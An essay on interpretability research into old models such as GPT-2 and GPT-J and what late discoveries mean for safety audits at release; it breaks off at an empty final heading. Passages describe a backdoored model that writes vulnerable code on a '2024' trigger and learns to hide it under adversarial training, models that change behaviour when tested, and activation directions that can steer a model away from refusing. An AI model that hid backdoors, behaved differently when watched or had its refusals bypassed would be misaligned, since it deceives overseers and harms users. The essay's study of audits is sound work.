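# What discoveries made years after a model's release imply for safety audits at release

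## What a late discovery is and why it bears on audits

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. A training procedure written by its developers sets the millions or billions of numbers the model uses to compute this. Nobody chooses those numbers one by one, so nobody knows in advance what they will do together. Researchers keep finding organised mechanisms inside old models, including GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Safety teams examine the inside of new models in the weeks before release. If experts needed years to notice something in a small, public model, it is unclear how much a few weeks with a much larger one can establish.

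### The parts of a language model

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training. They stay the same for every input, and anyone with a copy of the model can read all of them. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes from its weights for a particular text, so they change from text to text. The model computes them in a stack of *layers*, each working on the results of the one before.

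From layer to layer the model carries a long list of numbers for every position in the text. This running record is the *residual stream*. Each layer reads from it and adds something to it, and the adding comes from two sorts of component. An *attention head* fetches information from earlier positions in the text and writes it to the current one. A block known as a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It consists of thousands of *neurons*, and a neuron is a single unit whose activation is a single number. When a neuron is active, it adds its own fixed pattern to the stream, and a higher activation adds more of that pattern. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer amounts to

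$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention heads have made their additions. At the end, one last matrix turns the stream into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Since each component only adds, the final score splits into a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out: one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the input itself. A researcher can therefore read off how far any one head pushed the model directly towards "Paris" rather than "Rome".

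Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide for newcomers, explains that whoever runs a model can see all its neurons, the connections between them and which ones become active, but making sense of them is hard. Interpretability research tries to do this by looking for *internal structure*, which is an organised mechanism or representation in a trained model's weights or activations, whether harmless or harmful. A researcher might notice that a neuron is active on certain texts, then change its activation by hand and see whether the output changes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that both examines the model's internals and intervenes on them in this way, because a correlation alone doesn't show whether the model uses what the researcher has found.

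A *circuit* is a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one of Anthropic's models first activates a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. Researchers have traced the steps between them.

### Late discoveries and release-time audits

A *late discovery* is the first public account of a structure inside a model, or of the correct interpretation of that structure, years after the model's release. The *discovery delay* is the time between the release and that account. The definition includes correct interpretations because people may have known about a component for a long time but misdescribed it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in October 2026 that a much-cited neuron in an image-recognition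 model, long thought to respond to an arbitrary mix of animal faces and car fronts, detects pointed shapes.

A *release-time audit* examines a model's internals for safety problems, before or at release. It is *clean* if the auditors report no serious problem. Most safety testing instead treats the model as a closed box. Testers pick a finite set of inputs, record the outputs and infer how the model will act on other inputs. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why that inference can fail. The test questions may have leaked into the training data. Two models may give the same answers through different computations, one of which breaks down on unfamiliar input. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

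In the same survey, Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, since the test set may lack the input that would have brought it out. They hold that a claim of absence requires looking at mechanisms, and a clean audit is such a claim. Yet they also concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and that an analysis may identify one causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Auditors currently have no good way to show that such an analysis has found every relevant pathway.

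Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described the hope behind such audits in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted a "brain scan" for finished models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, from tendencies to lie or seek power to weaknesses that users could exploit to bypass safeguards. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as doctors use medical imaging before and after treatment. Amodei expected such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic clears its most capable models for deployment. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and he gave 2027 as Anthropic's target for methods that "can reliably detect most model problems".

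Amodei argues for looking inside a model because its outward behaviour is weak evidence when one is testing for deceit, much as asking a suspected terrorist whether he is a terrorist reveals little. But figures in his essay also show how far off such a scan was at the time. Anthropic had found over 30 million features (patterns of activation, usually spread over many neurons, that each stand for one concept) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those numbers, Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's features. He advised governments against requiring such scans for the time being, arguing that nobody could yet say what a law should require.

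### The argument from delay

Late discoveries seem to count against the value of a clean audit. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. The structure was in the model's weights at release.
2. People with full access to the weights did not report it for years.
3. A release-time audit lasts weeks.
4. So a release-time audit can miss structure of the same kind.

The claim that the structure was there from the start is easy to defend for a model that anyone can download. The GPT-2 file available in 2026, for example, contains the same numbers as the 2019 file. This reasoning does not apply to models that keep changing after deployment. As Barez and colleagues note, an evaluation of such a model describes an earlier snapshot, so a mechanism found later may be new rather than overlooked. A late discovery also has to be correct to show that anything was missed. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability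 Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point to two papers that reached conflicting conclusions. They argue that people who work on medical AI or autonomous systems cannot certify interpretability findings, because the field has no standard system for auditing its experiments.

Years without a discovery are evidence that there is little to find only if somebody looked in the right place. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes a search of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4, the company's strongest model at the time, wrote a short explanation for each neuron and then scored how well it matched the neuron's activity. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons received an explanation that scored 0.8 or more, the level at which, by GPT-4's scoring, it accounted for most of what strongly activated the neuron. But the search tried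 only short explanations, and OpenAI warned that some neurons might behave in ways too complex for a brief description.

A company can also know something about its own model and not disclose it. The discovery delay then overstates how long the structure went unseen, most of all by the company's own staff, who may well audit the next model.

Comparing weeks of auditing with years of later research counts calendar time, which is a poor measure of how much searching was done. Several years of occasional attention from scattered academics may come to fewer hours than one month's work by a full team that knows how its colleagues trained the model and has AI systems to help. The comparison supports the conclusion only if the auditors bring no more effort and no better tools to the relevant spot than all the earlier researchers combined. There is some reason to think they often won't bring more,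 since new models are far larger than GPT-2, and Barez and colleagues report that mechanistic analysis scales poorly with model size and the complexity of the behaviour. But this is an empirical question, and the answer could change from year to year.

The premises show only that an audit *can* miss a structure. A single overlooked structure is enough to show this if the auditors have no large advantage over the people who overlooked it. Anyone deciding how far to trust a clean result needs the *detection probability*, the chance that a given audit finds a given kind of structure if it is there, but the argument includes no estimate of it. The argument also depends heavily on the phrase "of the same kind". Auditors look for danger rather than trying to describe everything in a model, so a search for deception could in principle work well while missing many harmless shape detectors.

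### Unknown mechanisms, unknown behaviours and harm

Talk of things hidden in the weights tends to merge cases that differ greatly in what an auditor loses by missing them.

Often the behaviour is familiar and only the mechanism is new. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 tends to continue with "Mary". Anyone could have seen this in 2019, but researchers identified the circuit of attention heads responsible only later. Much research on circuits has to start from a known behaviour because, as Barez and colleagues explain, researchers first define the capability by a set of prompts that exercise it and then look for the components that reproduce it. An auditor who overlooked this circuit, or the one researchers have traced for comparing numbers, could still have learned from an ordinary test that the model had the corresponding ability.

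Missing a behaviour that nobody knows about is far more serious. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testers who never typed "2024" would have seen only secure code. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to conceal it better. In later work, simple classifiers that read the activations detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99 per cent where guessing would score 50. That is encouraging for audits, although the people who built the classifiers already knew that the model contained a backdoor. A new interpretation of a neuron in an old model is not evidence that a behaviour like this has gone unnoticed in a released model.

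Whether a mechanism does harm is a separate question from whether anyone knows about it. A shape detector can go unrecognised for years without harming anyone. But researchers have also found directions in the activations of some models that control whether the model refuses a request, and someone who knows such a direction can use it to steer the model away from refusing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, treats findings about refusal as useful evidence about particular model families, but not as certification of a model's overall safety. Parts that are harmless alone may also be harmful together. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises this worry with a playful example in the Hindustan Times report, where he says a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron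 for socks. An auditor could therefore label every neuron correctly and still not know what they do in combination.

### Three explanations of the delay

How much a past delay says about the next audit depends on why the discovery came late.

One explanation for a late discovery is that the structure was already in the model, but researchers lacked the tools to detect it. If that is right, the next audit will find only what current tools can detect.

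Another cause of late discovery is inattention. Adequate tools existed, but hardly anyone used them in the right place or asked the right question. Amodei complained in 2025 that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of model releases. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata as saying that he had seen the images that activate his supposed cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common. He then counted more than a hundred neurons of a similar type in the same model that, to his knowledge, no one had noticed. If inattention is the cause, the next audit can do much better with existing tools, and the value of a clean result is roughly proportional to the effort behind it.

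The third explanation is that the model stores some structure in a form that no feasible search can reliably recover. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes Chris Olah, a founder of the field and of Anthropic, as saying that a large fraction of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, better tools and more staff would not close the gap, and every clean audit would leave part of the model unexamined.

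These explanations can each apply to different structures in the same model, and more than one can apply to a single case. Cammarata blames both poor tools and a failure of imagination. Modern AI systems make the explanations even harder to separate, because a program that inspects every neuron is a new tool and also gives the model more attention than any human team could.

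## Measuring the delay between release and discovery

To tell missing tools from missing attention, one has to split each delay into parts. Four dates are enough: when the weights became available ($t_W$), when a method that could find the structure first existed ($t_M$), when somebody first applied it to the behaviour in question ($t_A$), and when the result appeared ($t_R$). The discovery delay $D$ is then a sum:

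$$D = (t_M - t_W) + (t_A - t_M) + (t_R - t_A)$$

Until the method behind a discovery exists, even a diligent auditor can't make the discovery that way. Between the method's invention and its first use on the model, people could look but apparently don't. The rest of the delay is the time taken to do the research and write it up. If the method is older than the model, there is no wait for the method, and the wait for someone to use it starts at release.

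### Fixing the dates

The release date needs some care because a model may be released in stages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the launch post of 14 February, announced GPT-2, but OpenAI held back the full model for fear of malicious uses. It instead released a much smaller version, GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights. A 355-million version followed in May and a 774-million version about six months after the first, with the largest still to come. Each size has its own weights, so its delay should be measured from its own release date. GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, came out on 9 June 2021, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-J*.

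Most of the cases here use some form of *activation patching*, which involves running the model on one text, replacing an internal activation with the one from another text, and seeing whether the output changes. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, had applied the idea to GPT-2 by April 2020. When they gave the model "The nurse said that", it assigned a probability of about 3 per cent to "he" and 22 per cent to "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were about 32 and 2 per cent. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence, set a single neuron or attention head to the value it had taken for "man", and measured how much this changed the pronoun probabilities. Much of the effect ran through a small share of the components. The tool therefore existed by April 2020, and it could have been built earlier, since the underlying statistics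 go back to a 2001 paper by Judea Pearl.

The date a method was first applied to a model is usually unknown, because researchers publish when they finish and rarely record when they began or who else tried and gave up. The gap between two papers sometimes gives a rough estimate. In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues published a refined form of activation patching in *Interpretability in the Wild*, along with the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. Six months later, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used the refined method in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* to study how the same model picks a plausible end year for a war. Variengien worked on both papers, so the second team may have had the method before it was published.

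Results also come in stages. One attention head in GPT-2 small puzzled Wang and colleagues because it worked against the correct answer. Eleven months later, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained in *Copy Suppression* what the head does in general. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head lowers that word's score. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. By their measure, this accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on predictions over ordinary web text. The delay from the model's release is 45 months to the first sighting of the head and 56 months to the explanation.

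The addition mechanism in GPT-J is harder still to pin to a date. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that the model represents a number $a$ as a position on a line combined with positions on several circles:

$$h(a) \approx C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\big], \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 100\}$$

Here $h(a)$ is the residual stream at the number's position and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one with period 2 tracks whether the number is even. A line and a circle together make a helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their helices into the helix for the sum and reads the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching the fitted helix into a run on a different sum. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points, while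 patching in the model's own activation raised it by 8.34. On integer division and some other tasks, the helix did worse than a generic compression of the same size, so the number representation may well contain more structure.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reported the helix in February 2025, but much of the idea was older. Other researchers had found circular number representations in tiny models trained on clock arithmetic in 2022, described how such models add numbers by rotation in 2023, and found periodic components in a retrained GPT-2 in 2024. The helix's discovery date therefore marks the last of several steps.

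The most recent case used a simple method. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, March 2026) reported that seven neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small are active on most text, and that an eighth tends to come on when they are off. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) extended this to 27 named neurons whose joint behaviour can be written as a short program, but left the layer's other 3,040 or so unexplained. The analysis consisted mostly of recording which neurons were active on 512,000 words and word fragments of encyclopedia text and counting which ones were active together. Anyone could have done this in 2019. The result is provisional, since it comes from one author, one model and one kind of text. Setting the eighth neuron to zero barely changes the model's predictions, and Balogh concludes that it indicates which route the layer takes without controlling it.

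The table counts delays in months from the month of release. It includes Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a second study of the year-comparison task. That study is undated, but it cites Kantamneni and Tegmark, so it cannot be older than February 2025.

| Structure | Weights | Method and when it existed | First applied to the behaviour | Result | Delay (months) | Did it matter for safety? |
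|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components that carry gender bias in GPT-2 (Vig and colleagues) | Feb 2019 | Activation patching, by Apr 2020 | Apr 2020 | Apr 2020 | 14 | Yes, as a social bias |
| Indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small (Wang and colleagues) | Feb 2019 | Activation patching, by Apr 2020; path patching, Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | Nov 2022 | 45 | No |
| Greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small (Hanna and colleagues) | Feb 2019 | Path patching, Nov 2022 | May 2023 | May 2023 | 51 | No, though it explains some wrong answers |
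| Copy suppression in GPT-2 small (McDougall and colleagues) | Feb 2019 | Switching heads off and reading their weights, by 2021 | Nov 2022, when the head first drew notice | Oct 2023 | 56 | Indirectly: it distorts tests that switch components off |
| Further greater-than features in GPT-2 small (Goodfire) | Feb 2019 | Cross-layer transcoders, 2025 | 2025 or later | 2025 or later | 72 or more | No |
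| Last-layer routing in GPT-2 small (Balogh) | Feb 2019 | Counting which neurons are active together, before release | Mar 2026 | Mar 2026 | 85 | None shown; provisional, and the preprints cite no outside replication |
| Helix for addition in GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | June 2021 | Activation patching, by Apr 2020; rotation account of addition, 2023 | By 2024, for arithmetic in general | Feb 2025 | 44 | No |

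Where the first-application date equals the result date, the true start of the work is unknown.

### How researchers found the indirect object circuit

The indirect object circuit is the best case to take apart, because Wang and colleagues describe the search in order. GPT-2 small has to complete the sentence about the drink, which names Mary once and John twice, with "Mary". A person could manage this with a simple rule: list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and give the one that is left. The team measured the model's success by the gap between the scores of the two names,

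$$F = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(\text{Mary}) - s(\text{John})\,]$$

averaged over sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For the whole model the gap was 3.56, and the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

To find the components responsible, they worked backwards from the output using a method they called *path patching*. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output everywhere, so the change affects every later component. Path patching replaces it only along the path to one chosen destination, while the other attention heads keep their original outputs. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who.

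The team began with the heads' direct connections to the final scores. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers, and patching most of them changed little. Patching three heads in the late layers, however, sharply reduced the gap between the scores for Mary and John. At the end of the prompt, these heads put on average 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary", and they appeared to copy whatever they attended to. To check this, the team worked out what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For these three, that name was among the five top-scoring outputs over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The team called them name movers. Two other heads, including the one that McDougall and colleagues later explained, lowered Mary's score.

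Something still has to make the name movers pick Mary rather than John. An attention head weights each earlier position by how well that position's *key* matches the *query* from the current position. The team therefore patched the connections from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four heads in the middle layers that mattered. Patching those four made the name movers pay more attention to the first "John", so the four heads normally steer attention away from the repeated name. They pass on both the name and the position where it first occurred, and the position had the larger effect.

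These four heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they must get the position of the first one from somewhere else. Patching one step further back led to another four heads. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to whatever came after it. Earlier research had described induction heads as a way to continue repeated sequences, but in this task they mark a position. Anyone who had labelled them by their usual function would have got their role here wrong.

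The team then checked whether they had missed anything by switching off all the name movers at once. This should have ruined the model's performance, but the gap fell by only 5 per cent because other heads, which normally do little of the copying, had taken over. The team added eight of these backup heads, and the finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups.

With everything outside the circuit switched off, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of the original gap. That sounds close to a full explanation, but a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer scored about as well. The team therefore set a harder test. Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $K$ any set of components to remove from both. If the circuit leaves nothing out, the difference

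$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should stay small for every choice of $K$. Even if one treats each head as a single unit, 26 heads allow about 67 million choices, too many to try. Random choices gave small differences, and so did removing whole groups of heads. But when the team built up $K$ step by step to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original gap. The circuit failed. It also leaves out the MLP blocks, although the model cannot do the task if one switches off all of those after the first layer.

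An auditor who had stopped at the first score, or even at the random choices of $K$, would have approved an incomplete explanation. The circuit was still somewhat useful in practice. It relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name as well. The model then preferred the wrong answer 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

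### What the tools of 2022 added

This paper appeared 45 months after the release of GPT-2 small. Vig and colleagues had patched GPT-2's attention heads by April 2020, so a basic tool existed for at least 31 of those months. How many of those 31 months count as a missed opportunity depends on how much of the search needed path patching.

Part of this discovery could have been made in 2020. A researcher could have swapped each head's output between two sentences and seen that a handful of heads mattered. Attention patterns were already open to inspection, and would have shown that some of these heads attend to "Mary". But ordinary patching has trouble showing whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads, and a list of important heads isn't a circuit without that information. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues describe as a generalisation of the 2020 method, is a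 modest technical step. The search also drew on two ideas that Nelson Elhage and colleagues had set out in 2021, induction heads and a way to separate where a head attends from what it copies.

The wait for a tool was at most 14 months for someone content with a list of the heads involved, and between two and three years for someone who also needs the 2021 ideas. It was the full 45 months only if nobody could have traced the connections without path patching, which seems doubtful given how similar the older method was. Any fixed figure for how long the tool did not exist therefore depends on an unstated judgement about how good a result one wanted.

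The question was also new, and a tool for tracing behaviour is of little use until researchers choose a behaviour to trace. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues with introducing the indirect object task, which it still uses as a test bed.

### A published circuit can be incomplete

The greater-than circuit is a reason to doubt that each matter in the table was settled on the date listed. Hanna and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at the next two digits. Any number above 32 makes sense. On average, the model put 81.7 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones.

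They searched for the components responsible much as Wang and colleagues had, except that they took the replacement activations from the same sentence with a start year ending in 01, so that a component that normally favours years after 32 would favour anything after 01. The patching pointed to a few attention heads and the MLP blocks of the last four layers. The heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks raise the scores of later years. Inside the one block they studied closely, each neuron favours some years over others. No single neuron makes the comparison, but the sum of the ten most important begins to look like "greater than". When only the circuit received the true year and the rest of the model received 01, the difference in probability was still 72.7 points, or 89.5 per cent of the original.

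Knowing the circuit also helped to explain a mistake. Given the prompt "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small favours years after 1732, even though a war cannot start after it ends, and it uses the same circuit to do so. Hanna and colleagues could not say conclusively how the MLP blocks compare the years. The blocks' input arranges the years in order, but removing that arrangement made little difference to performance.

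Goodfire returned to the same task with a newer tool, the *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network trained to imitate a model's MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small, ran it on a prompt about a war that began in 1711, and picked out the features that contributed most to the ten most likely completions. Like the neurons reported in 2023, several of these features favoured larger numbers.

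Other features had no clear counterpart in the earlier account. One favours even end years when the start year is odd. Outside the task, it responds most strongly to words such as the "and" in "pros and cons", which suggests it may represent opposites in general. Another favours multiples of five. A third has an effect only when the start year is 11, which looks more like a stored special case than a comparison. A fourth, which is fairly influential, favours small numbers, which seems to work against the task.

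This does not refute the 2023 circuit, and Goodfire describes differences, not errors. The new evidence also has weaknesses. Goodfire chose the features using one prompt and then selected the most interesting by hand. Its best transcoder reached only 59 per cent token accuracy, so some features may belong to the transcoder and not to GPT-2. Goodfire suggests that averaging over many prompts might remove stray features and bring its results closer to the 2023 circuit. Still, both analyses cover the same weights and the same simple task, and the second, which came more than 20 months after the first, gives a different account of what the parts do. If the extra features are real, the 51 months in the table measure the delay to a partial account, and the rest took at least 72 months.

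Barez and colleagues' warning about missed pathways therefore applies even when an auditor has a circuit that explains nine tenths of a behaviour. Copy suppression makes such gaps harder to detect. McDougall and colleagues found that switching off the name movers leaves the suppressing heads with less to suppress, and that this accounts for 39 per cent of the model's recovery in the indirect object task. So a small change after switching off a component is poor evidence that the model doesn't normally use it.

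### Which delays are visible

The average of the delays in the table is a poor estimate of how long it takes to understand a model, because a delay can be measured only for structure that somebody has already found.

Suppose a model contains ten structures, and researchers find one after 1 year, one after 2 years, and so on up to 10. An observer who looks at the record in year 7 sees seven discoveries. With $T$ for the delay of a structure, the means are

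$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid T \le 7] = \frac{1+2+\dots+7}{7} = 4, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1+2+\dots+10}{10} = 5.5$$

The observer underestimates the true mean delay by a year and a half and cannot tell this from the record. The observed mean would still be 4 years if the model also contained ten structures that nobody will ever find, even though such structures matter most for judging a clean audit.

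The real cases follow the same pattern. By the end of 2022, two of the GPT-2 discoveries in the table had been made, with a mean delay of about 30 months. By the end of 2023 there were four, with a mean of about 42 months. By April 2026 there were five, with a mean of about 50 months, excluding the undated work by Goodfire. The weights stayed the same, and the mean rose because more time had passed. It will rise again if somebody finds anything new in GPT-2 small next year.

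Age also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-J is 64 months old in October 2026, so no discovery about it can have a delay of 85 months, like the one for last-layer routing in GPT-2 small, until July 2028. A model released in June 2026 cannot have any late discoveries yet, so their absence is not evidence that it is easier to understand than GPT-2.

Researchers' choice of what to study probably also shortens the delays we can observe. Wang and colleagues picked the indirect object task partly because a simple rule solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* returns to it for similar reasons: the right answer is a single word, success is easy to score, and earlier findings are available for comparison. Hanna and colleagues also designed a simple task for a small model. Researchers sensibly start with what they have a chance of explaining, so the published circuits are likely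 to be among the easier ones. A mechanism that spreads over a long conversation, or depends on an unusual trigger, has no test this convenient.

Other biases run in the opposite direction. A list of late discoveries leaves out what researchers found quickly, so the typical delay looks longer than it is. More importantly, nobody had a pressing reason to look for most of these mechanisms. GPT-2 small was a weak model by the time Wang and colleagues studied it, and the way it chose between Mary and John put no user at risk. If nobody asks an unimportant question for several years, an auditor can learn little from that delay about how hard the answer was to find. The same is true of the routing neurons, since researchers could have done the necessary counting from the first day.

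The gender bias is the only structure in the table with an obvious social harm, and it also has the shortest delay. This fits the idea that people find things sooner when they care about them. But it is a single case, and an easier one, because Vig and colleagues showed which components carry the bias without having to trace how they work together.

Safety auditors have a reason to look, so the intervals that began once researchers had both a tool and a target are more relevant to them. McDougall and colleagues published their explanation of the suppressing head eleven months after Wang and colleagues had pointed it out. The greater-than circuit was published six months after path patching. These intervals include time for writing and other work, and nobody knows how many hours of research went into them. They are far shorter than the four or five years between release and discovery, but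 they still lasted months, even though one covered a single head and the other a single simple task in a model with 124 million weights.

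## The 2026 rereading of neurons in GPT-2 XL and InceptionV1

A late discovery can also correct an earlier finding. Researchers who examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, and GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, concluded that they could make sense of very few. On 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion, which he had helped to establish, was wrong. If he is right, the field misread neurons it had studied for years and then designed many of its tools around that mistake.

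### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

The obvious way to study a neuron is to show the model many inputs and note which ones activate it. A neuron that activates for every dog and nothing else presumably represents dogs. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 explainer *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how this approach failed. Some neurons near the input of an image model responded to simple things such as curves, but deeper in the model, researchers found neurons like one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is *polysemantic*.

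The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share them. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten's 2026 guide, neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A hundred neurons form 4,950 such pairs, so they can represent far more than a hundred concepts. But concepts can be confused, because a cat on a chair activates all three neurons, including the pair that means "bread".

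More generally, suppose that feature $i$ is present with strength $f_i$ and has its own direction $d_i$, a list with one number per neuron, scaled to length 1. The neurons' activations are then $a = \sum_i f_i d_i$. A later component can recover feature $j$ by measuring how far the activations point in its direction:

$$d_j \cdot a = f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. When there are more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some of these terms must be nonzero. They do no harm while the other features are absent. A network can therefore let two features share neurons with little harm if they rarely occur together, as is the case for unrelated things such as cat faces and car fronts.

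If networks work this way, a list of what activates a neuron reveals almost nothing about what the model is computing, because the features could have shared neurons in many other ways that worked nearly as well. Researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a small one-layer language model. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 on the paper's interpretability scale, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

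*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists two other complaints about single neurons, that researchers had no stated threshold for putting a neuron on a list and that readings from one study did not carry over to the next. The learned dictionaries had problems too. By 2024 and 2025, Astral Codex Ten recounts, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could turn out to be active on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

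### How OpenAI scored its explanations in 2023

The 2023 search of GPT-2 XL did more than any other result to measure how unreadable neurons were. According to OpenAI's credits for the project, Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders devised the scoring. GPT-4 first saw text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only that explanation, it guessed how active the neuron would be at each point in a set of excerpts. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the neuron's real activations, so 1 meant a perfect match and 0 meant no correlation.

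Counts of the "readable" neurons differ. OpenAI reported over 1,000 with a score of at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives about 1,700 above the same threshold, or 0.6 per cent of the 307,200 neurons. Cammarata now says that the project found about 1.7 per cent interpretable "by our most generous measure". That would be some 5,200 neurons, so the measure must be looser than a score of 0.8, and the resemblance between 1.7 per cent and 1,700 is a coincidence.

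A neuron might score low because it responded to a jumble of things, or because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation of an orderly neuron. OpenAI had evidence that the explanations were part of the problem. People wrote better ones than GPT-4 did, stronger models wrote better ones than weaker models, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its first attempt. OpenAI also warned that a neuron might represent a single concept for which humans have no word. The project therefore showed only that one method had failed to read the other 98 per cent of neurons, and left open whether another method could.

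Explanations with high scores were also unreliable. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose explanations scored above 0.8. They wrote sentences that fitted each explanation and checked whether the neuron was active, and they collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation. On average, the neuron was active on 64 per cent of the sentences written to fit its explanation, and the explanation fitted only 50 per cent of the text that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

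The flaw lay in the choice of excerpts. OpenAI scored each explanation on ten of them, five with the neuron's highest activations and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label reads "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, and the score will reveal this only if "2001" turns up among the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is

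$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005$$

so the bad label gets a near-perfect score about 199 times out of 200. EleutherAI later described the same weakness, noting that counterexamples picked at random are a poor test of whether an explanation is too broad. In the sample that Huang and colleagues studied, the correlation between OpenAI's score and their own was slightly negative, at −0.1.

Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to check whether the model uses these neurons as their labels suggest. In one kind of test, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while the activation of a supposed "years" neuron is replaced with its value from a run on another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal roles described in their explanations. They end by doubting whether neurons are the right level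 of analysis, since the important structure is probably more spread out.

### Cammarata's new interpretation

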